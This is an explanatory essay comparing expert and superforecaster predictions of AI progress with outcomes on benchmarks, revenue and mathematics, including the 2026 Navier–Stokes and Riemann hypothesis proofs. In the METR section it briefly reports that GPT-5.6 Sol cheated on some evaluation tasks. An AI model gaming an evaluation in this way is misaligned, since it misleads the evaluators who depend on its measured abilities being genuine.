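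The experts had answered a different question. They were given descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress and asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each one at the end of 2030 as the best match for what had happened. The institute plans to resolve the question by polling the panel in December 2030. So 23% was the average prediction of a vote share. A footnote in the same report described the question differently again, as the probability that panelists would choose each scenario.

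Two readers pointed out the problem publicly, and one of them worked out how far apart the answers to the different questions could be. Let p be an expert's probability that progress will be rapid, a the share of the panel she expects to say "rapid" if it is, and b the share she expects to say so if it isn't. The share she should predict on average is:

s = p × a + (1 − p) × b

This is also her best answer under the institute's scoring rule for such estimates, which penalises squared errors. If she gives rapid progress a 10% chance, and expects a share of 90% if it happens and 15% if it doesn't, she should answer 22.5%. If she gives it a 30% chance but expects shares of 70% and 3%, she should answer 23.1%. Her answer equals her probability only in special cases, such as when she expects the panel to be unanimous and correct.

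The readers also objected to how the report described the scenarios. The report's first summary failed to mention in places that an outcome can be closest to the rapid scenario without matching it. In the slow scenario, AI handles about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots load dishwashers in some homes, yet the report described this as a plateau near current abilities. Anyone who expected less progress than the slow scenario describes still had to treat "slow" as the nearest match.

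The institute accepted the point about vote shares and changed the text to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. One of the report's authors defended asking about vote shares because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. That would make a direct question about the scenarios impossible to score, whereas forecasts of a vote share can be checked and rewarded. The author also argued that the mistake had no large effect on the report's main findings.

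That seems right for the finding that the median expert expects slower progress than the heads of AI companies do, since this finding also rests on other questions and would hold whether the true probability was 10% or 30%. But the correction can't fix the answers themselves. The scenario descriptions were about three pages long, and the report's authors confused the versions of the question, so some panelists probably did too, and one superforecaster on the panel said he had. The 23% is therefore probably a mix of predicted vote shares and ordinary probabilities, in unknown proportions.

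A later LEAP question avoids this confusion. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked directly for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms highly skilled professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave 80%. Experts also gave the year they would expect this if it happens before 2100, and the median was 2050.

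The institute's heading for this result gives 2050 without the condition. Someone who held both median views would give AGI only a 40% chance of arriving by 2050 (half of 80%). The experts' median date for a 75% chance, on the same condition, was 2065, which makes the chance by then 60% (75% of 80%). Interpolating between 2050 and 2065 puts even odds at around 2057, seven years later than the heading's date.

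## Forecasts of benchmark scores and revenue compared with results

Many shorter-term AI forecasts have come due since 2016, though forecasts for 2050 can't be scored yet. The 2016 survey's forecasts for individual tasks were about right on average. Most later forecasts of language-model scores were too low, some by a wide margin, though a few groups came close. Forecasts of AI companies' revenue were also too low.

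### Milestones from the 2016 survey

Respondents to the first AI Impacts survey estimated when each of 32 narrow tasks, such as folding laundry or writing Python code, would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely to be feasible. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, compared the median answers with what AI had publicly done by February 2023. Six and a half years had passed since the survey, but its definition of "feasible" allowed a lab up to a year to do the work, so he treated the forecasts as covering the first five and a half years.

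By his estimate, the medians implied that AI would have reached about nine of the milestones. He judged that it had reached ten.

| Chance the experts gave | Milestones | Reached |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 4 | 0 |
| 10% to 49% | 20 | 6 |
| 50% to 89% | 7 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 1 |

Levermore gives the experts a Brier score of 0.19 in one version of his analysis and 0.21 in another. Applying his method to the forecasts and verdicts he lists also gives 0.21. His method rounds down, so a task with a 10% chance by year three and a 50% chance by year ten counts as 10% between those years. He thinks this is unfair to the experts, but drawing straight lines between the forecasts for each task's three dates gives a similar score of 0.22.

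The experts were much better at predicting how many milestones AI would reach than which ones. Someone who gave all 32 milestones the same 31% chance would have matched their score of 0.21, although nobody could have known in 2016 that 31% was the right figure. When Levermore randomly swapped the experts' forecasts between milestones, the score worsened to 0.31, but he tried only one arrangement, and the average over all possible arrangements is about 0.27. So the experts had only a rough idea of which milestones would come first. They gave even odds or better to AI folding laundry and winning at StarCraft and Angry Birds, none of which Levermore counted as reached. They gave much lower odds to transcribing speech, writing Python and answering open-ended questions, all of which he did count. In his assessment, AI had progressed faster than they expected in text generation and coding, and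 more slowly in games and robotics.

He also checked whether the experts would have scored better by being generally more or less optimistic. Making every date 1.5 times more distant worsens the score to 0.26 or 0.27, and bringing every date closer by the same factor worsens it to between 0.26 and 0.29, depending on the version. This is decent evidence that the experts had no large general bias in either direction as of early 2023. They could still have had a smaller one, because in one version bringing the dates closer by a factor of 1.2 worsens the score by only 0.02.

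Levermore was uncertain how many milestones had been reached. His 90% interval runs from 7 to 15, and if the number was 15, the experts clearly expected progress to be slower than it was. Three months after the release of ChatGPT, he counted writing a high-school essay that would get high marks as not yet reached. He also counted only public achievements, although the respondents were forecasting what a lab could do if it tried.

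### MATH and MMLU, 2021 to 2023

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy, with a prize pool of $5,000 for each question. The forecasters predicted the best scores that AI would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each of the next four years. Two of the benchmarks tested language models: MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems that Steinhardt's own research group had released, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to postgraduate level.

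For June 2022, the forecasters predicted scores of 12.7% on MATH and 57.1% on MMLU, but the actual scores were 50.3% and 67.5%. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that both results were in the far tails of the forecast distributions. Progress was somewhat faster than predicted on a third benchmark, which used video, and somewhat slower on the fourth, which measures how well image classifiers resist deliberately misleading pictures.

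The size of the MATH miss was partly luck. Google published the 50.3% result, from a model called Minerva, on the day the question closed. The best earlier score was about 7%, so if the question had closed a day sooner, the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high. But the forecast covered a whole year, and the forecasters gave almost no probability to a jump this large in that time. Steinhardt had not expected it either. In 2021 he was surprised that the forecasters predicted more than 50% for 2025, a level AI reached three years early.

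Hypermind's interface limited how widely people could spread their probabilities, which may have made the forecasts look more confident than the forecasters were. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, said that without the limit there was perhaps a 40% chance that his range for MMLU would have included the result. For MATH, he was 90% sure that the result would still have been above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good track record, which used software without this limit. That forecast was for MATH scores in 2026, but the score reached in 2022 was already at about its 75th percentile.

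Steinhardt argued that the typical machine-learning researcher would have done even worse than the paid forecasters. He said he had thought the forecasts for MATH too optimistic, even though he expected faster progress than most of his colleagues did, and that someone had told his group the dataset was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. His argument is plausible, but he had no recorded forecasts from researchers to check it against, so he challenged them to record some for the following year.

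He took up the challenge himself. In July 2022 he spent an hour with his research group working out a forecast for June 2023, which Steinhardt (2022), in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*, explains step by step. The best MATH score had risen by about 2.9 percentage points a month since March 2021. At that speed it would reach 85% in another year, but progress on benchmarks usually slows after a big jump. At 60% of the speed, it would reach 71%:

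50.3 + 0.6 × 2.9 × 12 ≈ 71

The group then listed specific ways of improving on Minerva, such as training on more mathematical text and choosing better among several attempted answers. Adding up the likely gains also gave 71%. Steinhardt raised the forecast to 73%, partly because he had underestimated progress before and partly because the median on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, was 74%. He reached 82% for MMLU in much the same way.

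| Benchmark in June 2023 | Hypermind median | Steinhardt's median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 64.1% | 73% | 69.6% |
| MMLU | 72.5% | 82% | 86.4% |

(The Hypermind figures are from July 2022, a month before its forecasts closed. The MMLU result comes from *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers.)

Steinhardt was off by about four points on each benchmark, too high on one and too low on the other. The Hypermind forecasters were too low on both, and the MMLU result was again far outside their distribution. Steinhardt had noticed in advance that their MMLU forecast was too low. One existing model was strong on MMLU generally and Minerva was strong on its science questions, so a model that combined their strengths would score 74.2%, already above Hypermind's median forecast for a year later.

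*The AI Risk Spectrum* describes 2023 as another year in which forecasters underestimated progress. That is true of Hypermind but only half true of Steinhardt, whose MATH forecast was slightly too high. The paper that reported the 69.6% score also described a way of selecting answers that added about ten points, but Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, excluded it because the researchers had trained it on data that the question's rules didn't allow. If he had accepted it, the score would have been nearly 80% and his forecast would have been too low.

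He acknowledges that two questions are too few to establish that he was a good forecaster. But he had also written down his reasons, and most of the improvements he listed happened. He had left out that newer models would be trained on more data as well as being larger. He concluded that experts' formal forecasts deserve more trust than their opinions in hallway conversations, which he had in mind when he criticised experts the year before.

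### The 2022 tournament

The XPT's 169 experts and superforecasters made their forecasts at about the same time as Steinhardt, but for 2024 rather than 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) reports the probability each group had given to the actual outcomes on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a benchmark of reading-comprehension questions about long texts.

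| Benchmark | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |

Scores on all three benchmarks were much higher than either the experts or the superforecasters expected, but the experts gave each outcome at least twice the probability that the superforecasters did. If the three results were independent, they would multiply the odds in favour of the experts' view by about 17 (2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2). The real figure is far smaller because better language models raised all three scores together. AI also reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad sooner than either group expected.

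The experts may have done better partly because they kept up with the news. In the first stage of the tournament, in mid-2022, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%, slightly above the 50.3% that Minerva reached during that stage. Steinhardt suggests that the experts may simply have heard about the result before submitting their forecasts. The superforecasters raised their forecasts in the later stage but still predicted lower scores than the experts, whose median for 2024 was 80%.

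The two groups did about equally well across the whole tournament. By September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, covering nuclear weapons, bioweapons and climate technology as well as AI. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Well-educated members of the public did far worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. So the superforecasters' poor results on AI benchmarks don't reflect a general lack of skill. Participants also didn't always underestimate technology, since both groups were much too optimistic about green hydrogen and about capturing carbon dioxide from the air.

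The institute then compared the participants with two rules that require no knowledge of the subject: predicting no change and extending the current trend. Individual participants did not beat either rule. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

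This result is less damaging to the forecasters than it sounds, because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that barely moved, and a rule that predicts no change is hard to beat on those. The same rule would have done badly on AI benchmarks. On MATH, it would have predicted about 50%, while the experts predicted 80% and the actual score was higher still. A trend line is a stronger baseline, and anyone who forecasts AI progress should be able to explain why their forecast differs from it.

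### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The 421 people who answered the AI Digest survey around the end of 2024 forecast benchmark scores much more accurately. The research group Epoch AI analysed the results.

| Benchmark | Best score at the time | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result | Actual rise ÷ forecast rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
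| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.6 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |

The median forecast was also nearly exact on a fifth benchmark, FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Of the five median forecasts, two were almost right, two were too low and one was too high.

On Cybench, some respondents ignored the existing trend and reasoned only that the tasks looked hard. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores because these would draw attention to their models' hacking ability. On SWE-bench Verified, respondents expected companies to work hard on a benchmark they like to feature in announcements, and expected scores to climb quickly to the ceiling of around 90%. Epoch AI considers these arguments sound and is puzzled that scores didn't rise further.

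The results are a little less exact than the table suggests. The RE-Bench score covers only five of the seven problems and comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Nobody had tested some other strong models that might have scored higher. OSWorld's developers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so scores from before and after aren't fully comparable.

About a third of respondents also gave ranges they thought were 80% likely to contain the result. The result fell within 87% of the ranges for both RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, 86% for OSWorld, 77% for FrontierMath and 70% for Cybench. The average, 81%, is very close to 80%, but everyone who answered a question was forecasting the same result. The ranges were therefore tested against only five results, which is much weaker evidence than hundreds of separate forecasts would be.

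These respondents were not typical AI researchers. Most had found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X, and most of those with AI experience had five years or less. Half expected HLMI by 2030, whereas the 2023 AI Impacts survey estimated a 50% chance of it by 2047. Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 scored slightly worse on their benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later, though the difference was small enough to be chance. A person can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still think that high scores are poor evidence of how close HLMI is.

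The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that it would raise the cybersecurity rating from low to medium, 65% for the same change in model autonomy, and 30% for a change from medium to high in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI made all three changes, giving the forecasts a Brier score of 0.26, about what a forecaster would get by answering 50% each time. Respondents had doubted that models could give non-experts much help in making weapons of these kinds. But they overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

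### Coding tests and time horizons in 2026

LEAP's panel has forecast benchmark scores less accurately than the AI Digest respondents did. In November and December 2025, panelists forecast the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert had predicted.

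The experts' forecast was too low, but the miss is less dramatic than it sounds because the section had only 15 problems. Their 14% amounts to about two problems and GPT-5.2's 33% to five. A reader pointed out that when the panelists answered, four models had each solved one problem, and between them they had solved three different ones. The institute's question is settled by the best score that any model gets on any version of the problem set, so a single lucky run is enough. Forecasters should have allowed for this, and some did expect far more. A quarter of the superforecasters predicted at least 60% by 2030. Todd, whose October 2026 article compares many such forecasts with results, says AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025. Even the institute's lower figure is well above the median expert's forecast.

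Results caught up with forecasts of METR's time horizon even faster. METR measures or estimates how long skilled people take on each task, then fits a curve relating a model's chance of success to that time. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the model an 80% chance of success. LEAP's three groups had predicted an 80% horizon of 3 to 3.5 hours for the end of 2026, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

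The record was already above the public's median forecast of 3 hours. The experts' forecast of 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' 3.5 could be right only if the record barely rose over the next seven months. Todd had predicted 6 hours, and in October he thought that forecast was on track.

Some of this error was about what models could already do when the forecasts were made. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that its list is not a complete record of the most capable models, and that each evaluation typically takes at least one or two weeks. The panelists started from 1.5 hours, the longest horizon METR had published, but a stronger model may already have existed.

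Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest survey, had a similar experience with the 50% horizon. In January 2026 the longest horizon was about five hours. The trend since 2019 pointed to a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, but growth seemed to have sped up recently, so she predicted 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th percentile of about 40. The next month, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In March, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast already felt much too conservative. Todd gives a similar reason for his low forecasts in early 2025. He was unsure whether the faster recent trend would last, so he often chose a number halfway between it and the slower one, but the faster one continued.

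It may never be clear how far off Cotra's forecast was, because recent models are too capable for METR's test to measure reliably. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR calls any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. Only five of its 228 tasks take people that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some of the tasks. Its horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those attempts out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. The lowest of these figures is below Cotra's 20th percentile and the other two are above her 80th. METR said none of them was a robust measurement.

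In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the trend to account for uncertainty in the human completion times. The estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. A forecast of how fast horizons grow is therefore easier to check than a forecast of a specific number of hours, and the gap between 3.1 and 3.4 hours means very little.

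Some doublings can be harder than others even when the doubling time is steady. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The 2026 results still exceeded forecasts that assumed no slowdown, even though this finding might have led a forecaster to expect slower growth once models were past the easier range.

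METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) concludes that the abilities needed for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models were weaker where the work required judgment. METR's staff considered none of the new AI evaluations that the models designed useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Nearly all the benchmark forecasts scored so far concern tasks whose answers a computer can check. Forecasters who underestimated progress on those tasks may not have underestimated progress on work that requires judgment.

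### Revenue

Revenue is a useful check on benchmarks because customers pay for what AI does for them, whatever it scores on tests. The AI Digest respondents predicted the combined annualised revenue (a year's revenue at the current rate) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. The median forecast was $16 billion and the result was $30.4 billion. Only 58% of respondents gave an 80% range that included the result, the lowest share for any question in the survey.

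Epoch AI considered whether respondents had confused annualised revenue with total revenue for the year, which is lower for a growing company. Of the 33 who explained their answers, nine clearly meant annualised revenue and only two clearly meant the full year's total, so this confusion probably isn't the main reason.

An outdated starting point explains more. The survey told respondents that the companies' combined revenue was $4.7 billion, but the OpenAI part of that figure dated from August 2024. By December the total was about $6.4 billion. The miss, a factor of 1.9, splits into two parts:

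30.4/16 = (6.4/4.7) × (4.75/3.4) ≈ 1.36 × 1.40

About half of the miss came from bad information about 2024 and half from underestimating growth in 2025. The error in the starting figure was almost equal to the gap between actual growth, a factor of 4.75 from the correct starting figure, and the factor of 3.4 that the median forecast implied. This split assumes that respondents thought in terms of growth rates, as many of their explanations suggest. Epoch AI puts more weight on the underestimate of growth, since even someone who started from $6.4 billion and expected revenue to triple would have predicted only $19.2 billion.

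Revenue exceeded forecasts again in 2026. Todd reports that LEAP's superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of the year. Citing Epoch AI's data on AI companies, he says the two companies had reached $100 billion by July.

Even *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario that depicts extremely fast progress, underestimated revenue. It projected that the leading AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion by Todd's figures. Yet Todd says that events overall have moved only 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. His own median forecast for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026 was $225 billion, which he now thinks could prove too high.

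## Forecasts of AI in mathematics compared with results

Forecasters' largest errors have been in mathematics. Experts put the odds at more than ten to one against AI reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. AI then solved a problem of a kind that researchers had expected it to solve in the 2050s, less than two years after they made that forecast.

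### The International Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest in which school students write full proofs for six problems over two days. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six, enough for a gold medal. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that three years earlier, the XPT's superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and its experts 8.6%. Other benchmark results also surprised both groups, but they had given those results higher probabilities.

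The medal alone is not strong evidence against the experts' forecasts, but the superforecasters had given it only a 1-in-43 chance. The experts had given it a probability 3.7 times as high, so the result favours their view over the superforecasters' by that factor.

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two well-known writers on AI risk, had given probabilities for the same event even earlier. Christiano, an alignment researcher, expected AI progress to be fairly smooth, while Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expected more abrupt jumps. In a public exchange in late 2021, they looked for a near-term question on which they disagreed and settled on whether AI would be capable of Olympiad gold by 2025. Christiano gave this less than 8%, and Yudkowsky gave it more than 16%. When Christiano restated the forecasts in February 2022, he wrote that a win would earn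 Yudkowsky one bit of credit, which means doubling the odds in his favour. That modest credit is about right for a single question on which both men thought the event unlikely.

Christiano was more confident that AI would fail a harder test, giving it a 4% chance of solving the contest's hardest problem, usually the sixth, by 2025. The sixth problem was the one both models missed that year.

### FrontierMath

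Epoch AI launched FrontierMath in November 2024 with several hundred unpublished problems whose answers a computer can check. Murphy and colleagues compare them to problems that a PhD student in mathematics might spend several days on. The best models at the time solved fewer than 2%. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist who had seen some of the problems, thought they would "resist AIs for several years at least". Timothy Gowers, another medallist, said getting even one of them right was well beyond what AI could then do.

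When LEAP asked its panel about the benchmark in 2025, the median expert predicted a score of 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public predicted 50%. Only 23% of the experts expected AI to reach 90% by then, the level that Murphy and colleagues count as saturation. Todd, who was on the panel, predicted 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025, and it reached 94% by September 2026, more than three years before 2030.

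Some forecasts were too low, but the AI Digest respondents' median forecast for the end of 2025 was nearly exact. They had an advantage over the mathematicians at the launch because OpenAI had since reported, in December 2024, a score of about 25% for its o3 model. Most of the unexpected progress came in the first nine months of 2026.

### When would AI solve a famous open problem?

The problems in FrontierMath have known answers. For long-standing unsolved problems, such as the Millennium Prize Problems, the median forecast in the December 2024 AI Impacts survey was about 2054. Mathematicians had solved only one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems by the time of the survey.

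LEAP set an easier standard in 2025, which AI could meet by either solving a Millennium Prize Problem or substantially helping a person to solve one. The median expert gave this a 60% chance by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave it more than 81% and another quarter less than 30%.

A 60% chance by 2040 sounds hopeful, but it leaves little for the first year or so. If the experts thought that the chance was the same every year, their forecast implies about 7% for the 14 months from mid-2025 to September 2026:

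1 − 0.4^(1.2/15.5) ≈ 0.07

The same calculation gives about 12% for someone who forecast 81%, and under 3% for someone who forecast 30%. Experts who expected AI to keep improving should have given the first 14 months lower probabilities than these, because they would have put more of the probability in later years.

According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, the Metaculus forecast for a proof of the hypothesis, probably the most famous of the seven problems, was still in the 2040s in July 2026. It was about 2035 just before the proof came out that November. He adds that many Metaculus users don't keep their forecasts up to date, so their real expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035, but still well after 2026.

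### What AI did in 2026

The unit distance conjecture was the first to be disproved. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. He showed that a square grid can give n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs, where c is a constant, and conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better. The grid's exponent approaches 1 as n grows. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its models had disproved the conjecture by finding arrangements whose exponent stays above 1 by a fixed amount. Will Sawin, a number theorist at Princeton, soon showed that this amount is more than 0.014.

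The proof uses number fields, number systems that extend the ordinary fractions. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon and Bloom (2026) published a shorter version that people had checked and generalized somewhat. They identify the model's step of letting the size of the number field grow without limit as new. The Mathematical Association of America attributes the success to the model working on the assumption that Erdős was wrong and to the way it kept applying known approaches until it found a counterexample.

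The first Millennium Prize Problem followed in September. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the open question was whether motion that starts out smooth can break down, with speeds growing without bound in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives a proof that it can. In the proof, an outside force drives the fluid, and a vortex spirals inwards and stretches out, shrinking as it speeds up so that its energy stays finite. The official problem allows an outside force as long as it is smooth, according to Quanta Magazine.

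OpenAI's staff started on 1 September, after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and set groups of AI agents to work on every Millennium problem that was still open. They asked some groups to prove that Navier–Stokes flows stay smooth and others to disprove it. After about 100 agents settled a related question about fluids without viscosity in roughly 50 hours, the staff moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes. They also used an AI tool to gather the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. The agents found the argument themselves. The successful group had about 10,000 agents and finished 88 hours after the first agents had started. Another OpenAI model then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step.

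Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution on 20 November. Hardly anyone noticed, because Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on the same day.

The Riemann Hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how the prime numbers are spread out. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) explains it to newcomers as the claim that the number of primes up to n is very close to what one would get if each whole number x had an independent 1/ln(x) chance of being prime, with an error that never grows much faster than √n. Equivalently, the hypothesis is that the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function all lie on a single line.

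Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that an unreleased version of Claude, asked by a staff member to prove the Riemann hypothesis, failed but made progress on a related problem. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros lie on the critical line, and Claude raised this to 67.2%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* said the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than a week earlier. James Maynard, a number theorist and Fields medallist, saw no path from Claude's approaches to a proof of the hypothesis.

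Maynard may well have been right about those approaches. Alpöge says the final proof descends from an argument by Stepanov that settles a version of the hypothesis in a simpler setting. His timeline begins with an OpenAI announcement on 6 October, and the proof was ready by 16 November. A forecaster who carefully assessed the existing approaches in August would still have missed the one that worked.

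Alpöge worked with Claude throughout. By his account, quoted by Mowshowitz, he combined two ideas in a simplified setting and guided the work to the right analogous situation, but Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, argues that AI could not have done it alone and that the result took months of guidance from an exceptionally talented mathematician. That is a fair reading of Alpöge's account, so the Navier–Stokes result is better evidence of what AI can do with little help. Alpöge's guidance makes no difference to LEAP's question, which counts substantial assistance from AI.

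The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean. On the day of its release, Sutherland (2026) reported in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 parts compiled without errors and that two independently written checkers accepted the whole proof. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof is correct. Aaronson had worried that an AI could exploit bugs in Lean to prove something false. Some of the communities' checkers come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof, which answers most of that worry.

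Such quick checking means that forecasts about mathematics can resolve sooner. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof would fill about 60,000 pages if written out. (Alpöge first said 250,000, but later admitted that this was a joke.) Human referees would need years to check it. A forecaster who added years of refereeing after a discovery therefore included a delay that no longer exists.

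### Doubts that known problems lead to new ones

Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium-class problem by December 2027. He says he didn't expect FrontierMath scores to rise so fast, and that he expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights.

Models began solving open problems almost as soon as they could solve difficult test problems. A model disproved the unit distance conjecture in May, and the Navier–Stokes proof came in September, by which time the FrontierMath score had reached 94%. It was still reasonable to doubt that success on tests would carry over to open problems. Test problems have already been solved with existing methods, but an open problem may need a method that nobody has invented, and no test score can show whether a model would invent it.

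Part of the explanation may be that some open problems need persistence more than a new kind of idea. MAA's account of the unit distance result suggests this. The Navier–Stokes effort was also far larger than any exam. The agents produced about 130 billion tokens (pieces of words), which would take one person about 700 years to read without a break. A forecaster who pictured one model working alone would have underestimated what thousands could do together.

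The wording of the questions may also have misled people. AI Impacts and LEAP both asked about a class of problems, and solving any one of them counted as a success. Six Millennium problems were open. If AI had an independent 5% chance of solving each one in some period, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. Someone who thought about a typical problem and answered 5% would give far too low a forecast. OpenAI's agents attempted all six in September, and the company reported a solution to only one.

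This can't excuse the forecasts for the Riemann hypothesis, a single problem chosen in advance. Yudkowsky makes this point in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, saying that after the earlier results one could still ask whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it. When someone asked Claude for the chance of a proof within a 40-day window, it answered 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". Claude later said its biggest mistake was not treating the question as a hint that a proof might already exist.

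A few people did expect such results. Todd names Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, whose July 2025 forecast Marcus dismissed as "pure fantasy". At a dinner the evening before the Riemann announcement, someone asked Aaronson whether a proof was still several years away, and he replied that nobody should be sure of such things any more. By then, AI had proved that the zeros lie within 3/8 of the line.

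After the proof, opinion moved sharply the other way. Another famous open problem, P versus NP, is whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Within a week, the price on a real-money prediction market implied a chance of over 50% that someone would settle it before 2028, up from 5%. Mowshowitz calls the rise an overreaction, although he thinks 5% was too low.

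### Low scores on a linear scale

Todd also attributes his misses to how he compared percentage gains. He hadn't fully appreciated that, when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big as one from 10% to 20%. He had been treating it more like a rise from 10% to 12%.

Suppose the best score on a benchmark goes from 2% to 4% in three months. A forecaster who expects steady progress has to decide whether to hold constant the number of points gained, the ratio between successive scores, or the ratio between successive odds (problems solved divided by problems not solved).

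| Months after the first score | Same gain in points | Same ratio of scores | Same ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 3 | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| 6 | 6% | 8% | 8% |
| 9 | 8% | 16% | 15% |
| 12 | 10% | 32% | 26% |
| 15 | 12% | 64% | 42% |
| 18 | 14% | 128% | 60% |

After a year the first forecaster expects 10% and the other two expect around 30%, although all three started from the same two scores. The ratio of scores can't stay the same for long, since nobody can score 128%. Keeping the ratio of odds the same avoids this. It amounts to steady progress on the log-odds scale:

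log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the score as a fraction. This scale behaves almost exactly like a logarithmic one when scores are low, and it flattens out near 100%. It suits a benchmark on which most problems are moderately difficult and a few are very easy or very hard. A model that improves steadily will solve a few problems at first, then many in a short time, and then the last few slowly.

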